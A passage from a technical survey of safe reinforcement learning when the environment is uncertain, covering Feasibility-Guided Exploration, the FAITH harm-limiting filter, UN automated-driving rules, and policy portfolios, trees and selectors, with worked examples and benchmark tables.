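So and colleagues therefore let the algorithm look for the set of environments as well as the policy. Their method is called Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE). A list of parameters $\theta$, such as braking power and starting speed, specifies each environment, and $\Theta$ is the set of all parameters under consideration. Let $F(\pi, \theta)$ be 1 if policy $\pi$ ever enters an unsafe state under $\theta$, and 0 if it never does. The aim is to find the largest subset on which one policy always stays safe:

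$$\max_{\Theta' \subseteq \Theta} |\Theta'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta'} F(\pi, \theta) = 0.$$

The policy receives $\theta$ as an input, so it can behave differently in each environment. This removes every conflict between environments, so the largest subset consists of all environments that have a safe policy of their own. In the ten-round example, this subset excludes only E4.

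The dynamics are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always have the same result. One safe run therefore proves that an environment is feasible, at least for the length of the run, but a crash does not prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the latest runs would treat each crash as evidence that the environment is infeasible.

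To correct for this, FGE trains its classifier on a mixture. A share $\alpha$ of the examples comes from a store of all parameters on which the policy has ever been safe, and these always carry the label "feasible". The rest come from the current policy's runs, with the observed outcome as the label. For a parameter in the store, the ideal output is

$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha\, d(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)\, p_\pi(\theta)}{\alpha\, d(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)},$$

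where $d(\theta)$ and $\rho(\theta)$ are the densities of the parameter in the store and in the current runs, and $p_\pi(\theta)$ is the current policy's chance of staying safe.

Suppose the current policy fails on a parameter that an earlier version solved. A classifier trained only on current runs would output 0. With the mixture, if the two densities are equal, the output is 0.5 at the default $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.75$. A threshold then turns the output into a yes or no. For a parameter that no policy can make safe, the ideal output is always 0. A feasible parameter may also get 0 until the policy first succeeds there, so the classifier errs on the side of caution. This theorem assumes a perfectly trained classifier, but a real neural network generalises from nearby parameters and can classify an infeasible environment as feasible.

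Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy runs in environments from three sources: the designer's original distribution, an explore distribution and a rehearsal buffer.
2. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates the policy to reduce failures.
3. The parameters of every safe run go into the store.
4. The feasibility classifier trains on the mixture, while a second classifier learns to predict where the current policy succeeds.
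5. The stored parameter on which the current policy seems most likely to fail goes into the rehearsal buffer.

The explore distribution contains only parameters that the classifier currently marks as infeasible. Without this distribution, a weak policy would fail in most environments, the store would stay small, and the policy would get little training outside the store. The drawback is that some training happens in environments that cannot be made safe, since no number of failures proves that they can't.

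The rehearsal buffer restores worst-case training, but only over environments known to be feasible. Under idealised conditions, training on all past worst cases together makes the average policy converge to the best achievable worst-case performance. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, and So and colleagues leave a convergence proof as an open problem.

### How much more FGE covers

So and colleagues tested FGE on a toy navigation task, a driving task, two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a lunar lander controlled from images. They compared it with eight other ways of choosing training environments, all using PPO.

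Nobody knows the true feasible set in these tasks, so the researchers counted a parameter as feasible if any method had made it safe in any training run. They then looked at the hard parameters, those that some method had solved but domain randomisation never had. In the MuJoCo tasks, FGE covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method. Across the harder environments, the other methods fell 40% to 90% short of FGE.

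FGE also covered nearly 100% of the feasible parameters in every environment. However, parameters counted as feasible only if at least one method found a safe policy for them, so some of those FGE left out may still have safe policies.

The results for RARL, a method that trains against an adversary, fit the snowstorm argument. RARL had the second-best gain on hard parameters in three of five environments, but it consistently failed on more of the parameters that domain randomisation could solve than the other methods did.

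The gains came largely from which conditions FGE trained on. In one MuJoCo task, a one-legged robot must recover from a small gap between two platforms. It soon learned to stay safe on flat ground, and FGE eventually used a third of its samples on the gap, which the robot then mastered. Removing the explore distribution greatly reduced coverage in the driving task. Removing the rehearsal buffer reduced the gain less, but training became unstable and the policy failed in more of the easy conditions.

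Several of the competing methods choose environments by regret, the gap between the policy's result and the best possible one. Regret is zero in a hopeless environment, so in principle choosing by regret also excludes such environments. In practice, the best possible result is unknown and has to be estimated. PAIRED estimates it by training a second policy, but if both policies fail in a hard but feasible environment, the estimated regret is zero and the second policy gets no signal to learn from. FARR trains a separate policy for each environment it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation and may still fail to find a safe policy.

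FGE does not use reward, but it can select training environments for methods that do. In the toy task, So and colleagues added a penalty for control effort and combined FGE with two constrained-learning algorithms. The combinations achieved much better trade-offs between reward and coverage than the same algorithms with domain randomisation.

### If the environment is hidden or random

When the policy doesn't receive $\theta$, environments can conflict again. The agent might succeed in E1 at one point in training and in E2 at another, so the store would contain both, even though no single policy can guarantee zero violations in both. The designer would have to choose which one to drop. Finding the largest subset of environments that one memoryless policy can cover is also at least as hard as solving the 3-SAT puzzles of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, because that subset includes every environment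 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Random dynamics make the labels unreliable. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of passing its first run, and that one success would put the environment in the store permanently. The designer would have to choose an acceptable probability of failure and test each environment repeatedly, an extension that So and colleagues leave to future work. For a failure rate below 1%, the calculation from the previous section gives 299 clean runs per environment.

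### What to do outside the retained subset

The simplest response to an environment outside the subset is to refuse to start. A delivery drone can stay on the ground in a storm if it can recognise the storm before take-off. The policy trees in the next section also mark environments that no policy can satisfy, and the designer must again choose how to respond to them.

Whether to refuse an environment should depend on whether the final policy is safe there, even if another policy could be. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy stays safe forever. FGE's classifier estimates the larger set of environments in which at least one policy can stay safe. The final policy may fail in some of these, including ones that an earlier version solved, so the designer still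 has to test it before allowing it to start.

Handing over to a person, like handing over to a backup policy, helps only if it makes some new action possible. On the icy road, a human driver who takes over 50 metres from the car in front, closing at 20 metres per second, has the same brakes and will also crash. The person could have prevented the crash by deciding much earlier to take another route or postpone the trip.

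Once a violation is unavoidable, the system can still limit how bad it is. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, present a controller that does this without a separate emergency mode. They use a harm function $h(s)$ that is positive in unsafe states and increases with the severity of the violation. A policy's peak harm $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the highest value of $h$ that it ever reaches from state $s$, and $V_r^\pi(s)$ is its expected reward. The goal depends on whether any policy can stay safe:

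$$\begin{cases} \max_\pi V_r^\pi(s) \ \text{ subject to } V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 & \text{if some policy is safe from } s, \\[2pt] \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because harm has degrees, policies no longer score the same when none of them can avoid harm. If $h$ measures speed on impact, for example, a crash at walking pace counts as better than one at full speed.

FAITH learns an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the lowest peak harm that remains achievable after action $a$ in state $s$. A task policy, trained only on reward, proposes an action $a$. A second network, the filter, replaces it with an action $a'$ that makes

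$$\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\{Q(s, a') + \delta,\ 0\}$$

as small as possible, where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If safe actions exist, the filter picks one close to the proposal. If none exists, the second term stays positive whatever the filter does, and the large weight pushes it towards the action with the lowest predicted harm. An ideal filter comes within $D^2/\lambda$ of that minimum, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. The task policy trains with the filter in place, so it learns to earn reward despite the corrections.

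### FAITH in simulation

In the simplest test, a point moves along a line with limited acceleration. It has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, while the reward pulls it towards targets 2 units away. A point at 0.9 that moves outwards at speed 0.8 is still in the safe zone, but even with maximum braking it will reach 1.22. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were infeasible in this way. FAITH stayed safe from every feasible start, with an average return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the mathematically optimal controller. From the infeasible starts, its average peak harm of 0.15 matched the optimum. A policy trained with a fixed penalty weight of 100 did equally well on harm. When the maximum $\lambda$ was cut to a quarter of its usual value, FAITH left the safe zone from almost every feasible start.

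Zhang, Singh and colleagues also simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of regions reserved for people. When the robot only had to walk, FAITH kept it out in 99.95% of runs and retained 97% of the return the robot earned without a filter. In a harder version, the robot received a push at the start. They compared FAITH with a barrier method, set to several levels of caution, that treats the robot as a point that can change velocity instantly.

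| Controller in the push test | Safe runs | Return | Average peak penetration where all controllers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.5% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier method, most cautious setting | 84.5% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier method, setting with least penetration | 78.6% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 85.5% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

FAITH had slightly more safe runs than the barrier method and slightly less penetration, though penetration varied widely between runs. It earned much less return because the robot gives up its balance when it has to. After a strong push, the robot falls away from the protected region and shields its head and hands. In a demonstration, a physical robot fell away from a row of boxes in the same way, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues collected no safety statistics there.

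The robot behaves this way because FAITH defines harm as entering the protected region, so a fall outside it doesn't count as harm. The measure also ignores the force of an impact and any injury it causes. Because it records only peak harm, it ignores duration too, so leaning on someone for a minute counts as slightly less harmful than bumping into them a little deeper for an instant. Since the harm estimate is learned, FAITH doesn't guarantee safety where it is possible or the least harm where it isn't.

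### Automated driving: the restricted domain and the emergency stop

Carmakers already restrict automated driving to an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a draft United Nations technical regulation that would require manufacturers to specify the domain's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. Users would also have to get immediate feedback on whether their attempt to switch the system on has succeeded.

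The draft makes a distinction similar to the one between FAITH's two regimes. The automated driving system (ADS) must not cause a collision, but "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". UN News (2026) reports that the regulation also requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

The final text became Global Technical Regulation No. 26 in June 2026. It must be adopted into national law before it applies, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains for Canada. A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, Regulation No. 185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December.

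When an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it must reach what the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition, often known as a minimal-risk stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the vehicle should end up stationary with its parking brake on, for instance in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. The requirements specify when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE proposes clarifying that a vehicle that leaves its domain must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not a person is available to take over.

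Stopping can be dangerous because it happens outside the domain, where nobody has shown that the vehicle drives safely. A car that halts in its lane on an icy motorway, for example, may be hit from behind. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not when it stops in an unsafe place. The reports could therefore miss some cases in which the fallback itself causes danger.

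If the vehicle doesn't notice that it has left its domain, the exit won't trigger a stop. A mapped boundary is easy to detect, but black ice may not be. The rules for driver-assistance systems published on EUR-Lex state that these systems may fail to recognise some environmental conditions. They rely on a driver who stays in control, which a fully automated car may not have.

In the cruise-control example, the policy would then receive the wrong $\theta$. Suppose the car is closing at 20 metres per second and begins to brake 30 metres from the car in front. That distance would be enough on a dry road, but on the ice the car hits the other one while still closing at about 18 metres per second. It can detect the ice once its wheels slip, but by then it can only make the crash less severe. UN News reports that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and that manufacturers must monitor performance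 after deployment. This monitoring may lead a manufacturer to narrow the domain, but only after the vehicle has been in danger.

A designer can protect against small errors by assuming the road is worse than the sensors indicate. If the car assumes it can brake at 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, it starts braking 50 metres away instead of 25. That is enough if the road is only moderately slippery, but unnoticed ice would require 200 metres, and a car that always kept that distance would be of little use in traffic.

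## Preparing several policies for different environments

When each environment has a safe policy but no single policy is safe in all of them, a designer can prepare several policies in advance and run the one that suits the environment. This avoids loosening the original limit or shrinking the uncertainty set, but a person or a sensor has to identify which environment the agent is in, or at least which of the prepared policies is safe there.

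### One policy, a few policies, or one per environment

The designer's requirement depends on whether the policy is chosen before or after the environment is known. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The last column gives the lowest worst case that memoryless policies can reach in E1 and E2.

| Requirement | In symbols | Violations in the ten-round example |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all environments | $\exists \pi\ \forall P:\ \pi$ is safe in $P$ | 5 |
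| $k$ policies, one of them safe in each environment | $\exists \pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\ \forall P\ \exists i:\ \pi_i$ is safe in $P$ | 0 with $k=2$ |
| A separate policy for each environment | $\forall P\ \exists \pi:\ \pi$ is safe in $P$ | 0 |

Each requirement is at least as easy to meet as the one above it. A robustly safe policy is a portfolio of one, and if a portfolio contains a safe policy for each environment, then each environment has a safe policy. In the ten-round example, "always left" causes no violations in E1 and "always right" causes none in E2, so two policies reduce the worst case from 5 violations to 0. Adding E3, where both actions are safe, doesn't require a third policy, but adding E4, where both are harmful, makes all three requirements impossible to meet.

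The two prepared policies have 0 expected violations only if the agent knows its environment before round one. Without that information, even the best history-dependent policy has 0.5 expected violations in its worst environment, because it has to learn from its first move which environment it is in. Suppose a sensor identifies either environment correctly with probability $r$. The agent runs the wrong policy with probability $1-r$ and then has 10 violations, so the expected number is $10(1-r)$. This meets the limit of 3 if $r$ is at least 0.7, but it is lower than the history-dependent policy's 0.5 only if $r$ is above 0.95.

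The requirements also differ in how hard they are to check. For memoryless policies and a finite list of environments, deciding whether any single policy is safe in all of them is NP-hard. Finding a separate policy for each environment only requires solving one constrained MDP per environment. That is easy for ten environments but slow for a hundred million, and someone may also have to store and approve all the resulting policies, so designers usually want a small portfolio.

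### How many policies are enough

The idea of choosing among $k$ prepared decisions comes from robust optimisation, where it is known as K-adaptability. Bertsimas and Caramanis introduced it in 2010, and Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann developed it for yes-or-no decisions in 2015. Subramanyam, Gounaris and Wiesemann (2017), in *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization*, describe a planner who makes some decisions $x$ now and also fixes $k$ candidate plans $y_1, \dots, y_k$. Once the uncertain quantities $\xi$ are known, the planner uses the best of these plans:

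$$\min_{x,\,y_1,\dots,y_k}\ \max_{\xi}\ \min_{i}\ \mathrm{cost}(x, y_i, \xi).$$

A plan that breaks a constraint has infinite cost. If all $k$ plans break a constraint for some $\xi$, the solution also has infinite cost, so a finite cost means that for every $\xi$, at least one plan is feasible. Subramanyam and colleagues point out that people already tend to prepare a few contingency plans instead of an ideal response to every possible future. In radiotherapy, another reason to keep the number small is that a doctor has to approve each plan.

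Kurtz (2024), in *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability*, calculates how many plans are enough to do as well as an unlimited choice of plans. If only the cost is uncertain, and $\xi$ consists of $n$ numbers, then $n+1$ plans are enough, provided the uncertainty set is convex and the cost is concave in $\xi$. The proof considers an opponent who picks $\xi$ to maximize $z$, the cost of the best available plan. Each plan adds one constraint, that $z$ can't exceed that plan's cost. The opponent's problem is convex and has $n+1$ variables, $\xi$ and $z$, so $n+1$ constraints are enough to determine the optimal value, and the planner can drop the plans that correspond to the rest.

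Safety limits are constraints, and uncertain constraints can require far more plans. Kurtz reports that Hanasusanto and colleagues found a case where every possible plan is necessary. The same thing happens in the ten-round example if there are $m$ actions and $m$ environments, and only action $i$ is safe in environment $i$. Under the limit of 3, a memoryless policy is safe in environment $i$ only if it picks action $i$ with probability at least 0.7. No policy can do that for two actions, so the designer needs $m$ policies. Raising the limit to 5 halves the number when $m$ is even, because a policy that chooses two actions equally often is safe in two environments.

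Kurtz also bounds the number of plans needed when the constraints are uncertain. The method divides the uncertainty set into regions in which each plan is either feasible throughout or infeasible throughout. Within each region only the cost matters, so $n+1$ plans are enough, or a single plan if the cost is certain. However, the number of regions can be very large. In a problem with 100 customers, 5 facilities and a demand of 10 per customer, the bound is on the order of $10^{15}$ plans, which is far fewer than the roughly $10^{70}$ possible assignments but still too many to prepare.

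With continuous decisions, even an unlimited number of prepared plans may not match the fully flexible optimum. Bertsimas and Caramanis had argued that $k$ plans approach this optimum as $k$ grows. Kurtz reports that Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier later found counterexamples where no number of plans is enough, and showed that Bertsimas and Caramanis's result holds under an adjusted continuity assumption.

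With a finite list of environments, finding the smallest portfolio is a set-cover problem. Each policy covers the environments where it is safe, and the designer wants the fewest policies that together cover the list. Kurtz proves that this problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method gives an approximate solution by repeatedly adding the policy that covers the most environments not yet covered. For $t$ environments, it uses at most $1+\ln t$ times the minimum number of policies, or about 5.6 times the minimum for 100 environments. The first step also gives a lower bound on the number of policies needed. If no policy covers more than 20 of the 100 environments, the designer needs at least five.

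In Kurtz's tests on a small packing problem, the greedy method needed far fewer plans than there were scenarios and never took more than 800 seconds. For memoryless policies in an MDP, though, even a single greedy step is hard, because finding the policy that covers the most environments includes finding a robustly safe one. The practical workaround is to choose the portfolio from a limited pool of candidate policies.

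### Policy trees

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) deals with families of millions of similar environments. In one example, a robot brings coffee to a desk in a room that also contains a chair. The robot scans the room on entering, so it knows the chair's position before it plans a route. The manufacturer wants a 99% chance of success for as many chair positions as possible. If the chair is in the upper left of the room, the robot can go round by the bottom right corner, and if the chair is on the right, it can follow the left wall. If the chair is near the entrance, no route meets the 99% target.

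A policy tree records a portfolio of policies and a rule for assigning environments to them. Each branch point splits the environments into smaller groups. Each leaf holds either one policy that meets the requirement in every environment of its group, or a mark showing that no policy meets it in any of them.

The algorithm starts with all environments in one group and solves a game to look for a policy they can all share. In each state the agent picks an action, and then an opponent picks the environment in which that action takes effect. A fixed environment is the case where the opponent picks the same one every time. So if the agent's policy reaches the target with the required probability however the opponent picks, it also does so in each fixed environment of the group.

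Losing the game does not prove that no robustly safe policy exists, because the opponent can switch environments along the way. In the coffee example, it can move the chair into whichever route the robot has taken. In the ten-round example, an opponent who picks after seeing each action causes 10 violations. With a limit of 5, the agent would therefore lose the game, even though tossing a fair coin in every round would be robustly safe.

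Another test lets the agent choose an environment from the group, as well as an action, at each step. If the agent still can't reach the required probability, then no policy works in any environment of the group, and the algorithm marks the leaf accordingly.

If neither test is conclusive, the algorithm splits the group and repeats both tests on each part. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with two environments in which the agent reaches the target with probability 0.6 against the opponent and 0.8 when it chooses the environments itself. If the required probability is 0.5, one policy works in both environments. If it is 0.9, neither environment has a winning policy. If it is 0.7, it falls between the two values, so the algorithm would split the pair.

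The opponent's choices help decide where to split. If it uses environment $i$ in one state and environment $j$ in another, putting $i$ and $j$ in different groups stops it from combining them. In a group with one environment, the opponent has nothing to switch between and both tests are exact, so the procedure always ends, after at most as many splits as there are environments. For E1, E2 and E4 with a limit of 3, the leaves would hold "always left", "always right" and the mark for no winning policy.

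After building the tree, the algorithm tries to merge policies. If two of them never prescribe different actions in a state that both can reach, one combined policy can replace them. In a rover-planning benchmark, merging reduced about 38,000 policies to 69. These are some of the results after merging:

| Benchmark | Environments | Share with a winning policy | Policies | Time in seconds | Speed-up over solving one by one |
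|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dodge-3 | 94 million | 100% | 246 | 1,453 | about 1,100 |
| obs-10-9 | about 400 million | 100% | 2,672 | 275 | about 1,200 |
| rov-100 | about 20 million | 46.9% | 69 | 728 | about 50 |
| uav-roz | about 4,000 | 98.9% | 1 | 36 | 2.7 |
| rocks-6-4 | about 7,000 | 100% | 2,238 | 108 | 0.2 |

In the dodge-3 benchmark, 246 policies covered all 94 million environments in under 30 minutes. Solving the environments one by one covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours, so the three largest speed-ups in the table are extrapolations.

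When the game is inconclusive, the method can produce far more policies than necessary. In the rocks-6-4 benchmark, a robot has to deliver coffee to four desks whose positions vary. A single policy that visits every cell of the room works for every arrangement of the desks, but in the game the opponent can always put a desk somewhere out of the robot's way. The method therefore kept splitting the set of environments, ended with over 2,000 policies, and took about five times as long as solving the environments one by one. In the uav-roz benchmark, merging reduced 234 policies to one that works wherever any policy does. The number of policies in a tree is thus an upper bound on how many are necessary, and a large tree doesn't prove that no robustly safe policy exists.

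The policies in these trees are memoryless and never randomise. Such policies are enough for a single requirement on reaching a target, but a policy that must meet several limits at once may need to randomise even in a known environment. An extension to constrained MDPs would have to allow randomised policies.

### Portfolios of a fixed size

A policy tree contains as many policies as the algorithm happens to need. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead fix the number of policies and measure how much reward the portfolio gives up. Let $V_P^\pi$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $P$, and $V_P^*$ the highest expected reward of any policy there. The regret of a portfolio $\Pi$ is

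$$\mathrm{Regret}(\Pi) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \Big( V_P^* - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_P^\pi \Big).$$

This is the largest shortfall in any environment when the agent runs the portfolio's best policy for that environment. It leaves out what the agent loses while finding out which policy is best. Engelen and colleagues measure that loss separately with an online selection rule.

The members' individual regrets don't determine the portfolio's regret. If the reward in the ten-round example is minus the number of violations, "always left" and "always right" each have a regret of 10. Together they have a regret of 0, because in each environment at least one of them is optimal.

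Engelen and colleagues give the example of an actuator, a part that moves a machine, with an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. The controller can use nine calibrations $c$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, and succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. Preparing only the calibration 1/2 gives a worst-case regret of 1/4, when the slip is 0 or 1. Preparing 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the worst-case regret to 1/16, and preparing five evenly spaced calibrations reduces it to 1/64.

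Smaller portfolios than these do equally well. The two calibrations 1/4 and 3/4 have a regret of 1/16, and the four calibrations 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 have a regret of 1/64. When designers choose the members by hand, spacing them evenly from one end of the range to the other can waste policies at the edges.

The example also shows why Kurtz's bound of $n+1$ plans doesn't carry over to policies in general. Only one quantity is uncertain, so the bound would be two, but removing any of the nine calibrations raises the worst failure probability from 1/256 to 1/64. The bound fails because the failure probability $(p-c)^2$ is convex in $p$ instead of concave. In an MDP, transition probabilities multiply over steps, so there is usually no reason to expect concavity either.

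For larger problems, Engelen and colleagues construct portfolios in four steps:

1. They divide the range of each uncertain parameter into 10 intervals, which gives 100 cells for two parameters.
2. They compute the best policy for the midpoint of each cell.
3. They evaluate each of these policies in the worst case over every cell, which gives each policy a profile of 100 scores.
4. They group the profiles into $k$ clusters with K-means, a standard clustering method, and keep the policy nearest the centre of each cluster.

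One benchmark is a controller for a data centre that regulates temperature and humidity while working through a queue of jobs. It has 330 states. The unknown parameters are how reliably the cooling works and how strongly the surroundings heat the room. The others are drone flights of three sizes, where wind makes a low corridor risky and sudden losses of altitude make a high crossing risky. To estimate regret, Engelen and colleagues drew 1,000 environments at random and took the largest shortfall among them. The figures are averages over three repetitions:

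| Benchmark | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 |
| Drone, small | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Drone, medium | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drone, large | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

For the drone, the regret is a shortfall in the discounted probability of landing, so it can't exceed 1. For the data centre, it is a shortfall in a total of energy costs and penalties that can reach 2,080. The second policy brings the largest single improvement in every benchmark. Construction took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes.

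The true regret may be higher than the regret in the table, because the worst environment is probably not among the 1,000 samples. The scores in the third step don't guarantee a limit on regret either, because they compare a policy's worst case over a cell with the best possible reward at the cell's midpoint, and the best possible reward elsewhere in the cell may be higher or lower. The worst case also treats the transitions of different states as independent, but this can only make a policy look worse than it is.

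An exact guarantee is hard to obtain. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether a given portfolio's regret stays below a threshold is $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. This is at least as hard as proving that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, though it can be done in polynomial memory. Choosing the best portfolio of at most $k$ policies is harder in general, because it adds a search over policies to the check over environments.

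A rectangular set makes the worst-case reward of a single policy easy to compute, because an opponent can minimize that reward in each state separately. It doesn't make a portfolio easy to certify, because the opponent then needs a single environment that is bad for every policy in the portfolio, and has to weigh lowering one policy's reward against lowering another's. The result concerns sets with infinitely many environments. For a short list, one can evaluate every policy in every environment.

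### From regret to a safety limit

Portfolio regret depends only on reward, so a portfolio with zero regret can still be unsafe. If the agent in the ten-round example earns a reward for each move left, "always left" earns the maximum in both environments. A portfolio that contains only this policy has zero regret but causes 10 violations in E2.

Even when regret is measured in violations instead of reward, a policy with no regret can be unsafe. In E4, every policy has 10 violations, so none has any regret, but none is safe. The data-centre benchmark subtracts penalties from the reward when the room gets too hot or too humid. These penalties make the regret depend on harm, but they don't keep the harm under any particular limit.

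The condition that a safety limit requires is

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{n}\ \big( J_{c_n,P}(\pi) - b_n \big) \le 0.$$

In every environment, at least one policy in the set must meet all the limits. The minimum over policies comes before the maximum over limits because a single policy has to meet them all. A robot doesn't satisfy this condition if one of its two policies avoids collisions but overheats the motors, and the other keeps the motors cool but causes collisions.

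The agent must then run a safe member, which needn't be the one with the highest reward. The pair of "always left" and "always right" satisfies the condition for E1 and E2. But if moving left earns a reward, a selector based only on reward would pick "always left" in both environments.

Dividing the environments into cells makes it possible to check safety even when there are infinitely many of them. If a policy in the portfolio keeps its worst-case costs over a cell within the limits, the portfolio covers the whole cell. Treating the transitions as independent never underestimates those costs, so a cell that passes is certainly covered. The scores of Engelen and colleagues can't guarantee anything about regret because they depend on a comparison with the midpoint. The safety check doesn't need that comparison because each limit is a fixed number.

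A cell that fails the check may still be safe. Suppose the actuator's failure probability must not exceed 1/64. The calibrations 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 cover every slip level, since one of them is always within 1/8 of the true value. But neither 1/8 nor 3/8 covers the whole cell from 0.2 to 0.3. Each has a failure probability of about 0.031, roughly twice the limit, at the end of the cell farther from it. If the designer splits the cell at 0.25, 1/8 covers the lower half and 3/8 the upper half. A failed check is therefore a reason to split the cell rather than add a policy, as in a policy tree.

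The last step of the construction should also change, from k-means to the greedy set-cover method. K-means groups policies with similar profiles, so the $k$ policies it keeps may not include a safe one for each cell. If only one candidate is safe in some unusual cell, clustering may well discard it. The greedy set-cover method can use the same table of candidates and cells, with each entry recording whether the candidate is safe throughout the cell. It adds policies until they cover every cell that any candidate can cover. The remaining cells should be split or examined for hopeless environments.

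Preparing several policies is not enough if the uncertainty set contains too many blends of environments. If it includes every blend of E1 and E2, the two policies cover only those in which going left causes a violation with probability $q \le 0.3$ or $q \ge 0.7$. Between these values, no policy meets the limit of 3, so adding policies wouldn't cover any more of the range.

### One policy that takes the environment as input

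The designer can also prepare one function that takes the environment's parameters as input, instead of a list of policies. In robust optimisation, such functions are called decision rules. *Machine Learning for K-adaptability in Two-stage Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts them with K-adaptability. With a decision rule, the later decision is an explicit function of the data, so the planner chooses that function's coefficients in advance. In reinforcement learning, the function is typically a neural network. FGE, the method from the previous section, trains such a network.

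A portfolio stored as plain tables holds one action per state for each policy, so it grows with every policy added. Ten policies for the data centre take only 3,300 entries, but the 246 policies for dodge-3, which has about 100,000 states, would take about 25 million. A network doesn't have to grow with the number of environments, although a more varied set of environments may need a larger network.

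Policies prepared in advance are easier to verify than a network that produces a different policy for each environment. Each prepared policy stays the same throughout its cell, the set of environments it is assigned to, so one worst-case calculation covers them all. The network's policy changes with the environment, so checking it at one parameter value doesn't prove anything about other values. Testing the network on randomly drawn environments can bound how often it fails, but doesn't show where. A doctor can also approve five radiotherapy plans, but not a separate plan for every possible parameter value.

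Training a network to handle a new environment may make it worse in others, so FGE keeps training on environments it has already solved. Adding a policy to a portfolio does not change the other policies, so earlier checks of them remain valid.

A network has to interpolate between the parameter values it was trained on, and this can go badly when different environments call for opposite actions. Suppose a rule correctly goes left at $q=0$ and right at $q=1$, and in between goes left with probability $1-q$. Its expected number of violations is $20q(1-q)$. At $q=0.2$ that is 3.2, over the limit of 3, although "always left" would have only 2. The rule makes no mistakes at either end, where it was fitted, yet it stays within the limit over less of the range than the two fixed policies do together. A real network may learn a sharper transition, but the designer has to test for that.

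Interpolation helps when the right response changes gradually. If the actuator accepted any calibration, the rule $c=p$ would never fail, and no finite portfolio could match it. The rule would also tolerate larger measurement errors. With a permitted failure probability of 1/64, the measured slip could be off by up to 1/8, compared with 1/16 for a portfolio of all nine calibrations. With only four calibrations, even a tiny error near the border between two of them can select the wrong one, so a designer may want more policies than coverage alone requires.

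A planner can also combine the two approaches. Subramanyam and colleagues prepare $k$ rules of the form $y(\xi) = y^0 + Y\xi$, where the decision changes linearly with the uncertain quantities, and use the best rule for each $\xi$. They show that this is a K-adaptability problem under conditions that include continuous decisions and a known cost function. The optimisation determines where to switch between rules, so the planner doesn't have to divide up the uncertainty set beforehand. Similarly, a designer could train a few small networks for separate regions, so that none has to interpolate between environments that require opposite actions.

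## Identifying the environment during operation and switching policy

A portfolio helps only if the agent runs the right policy for its environment, and often no sensor identifies the environment beforehand. The agent then has to infer it from what happens during operation. The selector is the rule for inferring the environment and choosing the policy.

A typical selector keeps a belief, which is a probability $B(P)$ for each environment $P$ in the uncertainty set. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

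$$B_{\text{new}}(P) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\, B(P)}{\sum_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} Q(s' \mid s,a)\, B(Q)}.$$

The selector raises the probability of environments in which the observed transition was likely and lowers the probability of the others. Once one environment is probable enough, the selector commits to the policy prepared for it. It keeps updating the probabilities afterwards so that it can correct a wrong choice.

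The selector doesn't have to tell all environments apart. "Always left" is safe in both E1 and E3 (in E3, neither action does harm), so the selector can choose it without identifying which of the two the agent is in.

### The safety budget

Gathering evidence can cause harm, and so can a wrong choice. Let $C_{\text{id}}$ be the expected safety cost during identification, and let $\delta$ be the probability of choosing the wrong policy. After the choice, the expected cost is $C_{\text{right}}$ under the right policy and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ under the wrong one. The agent stays within the limit $b$ if

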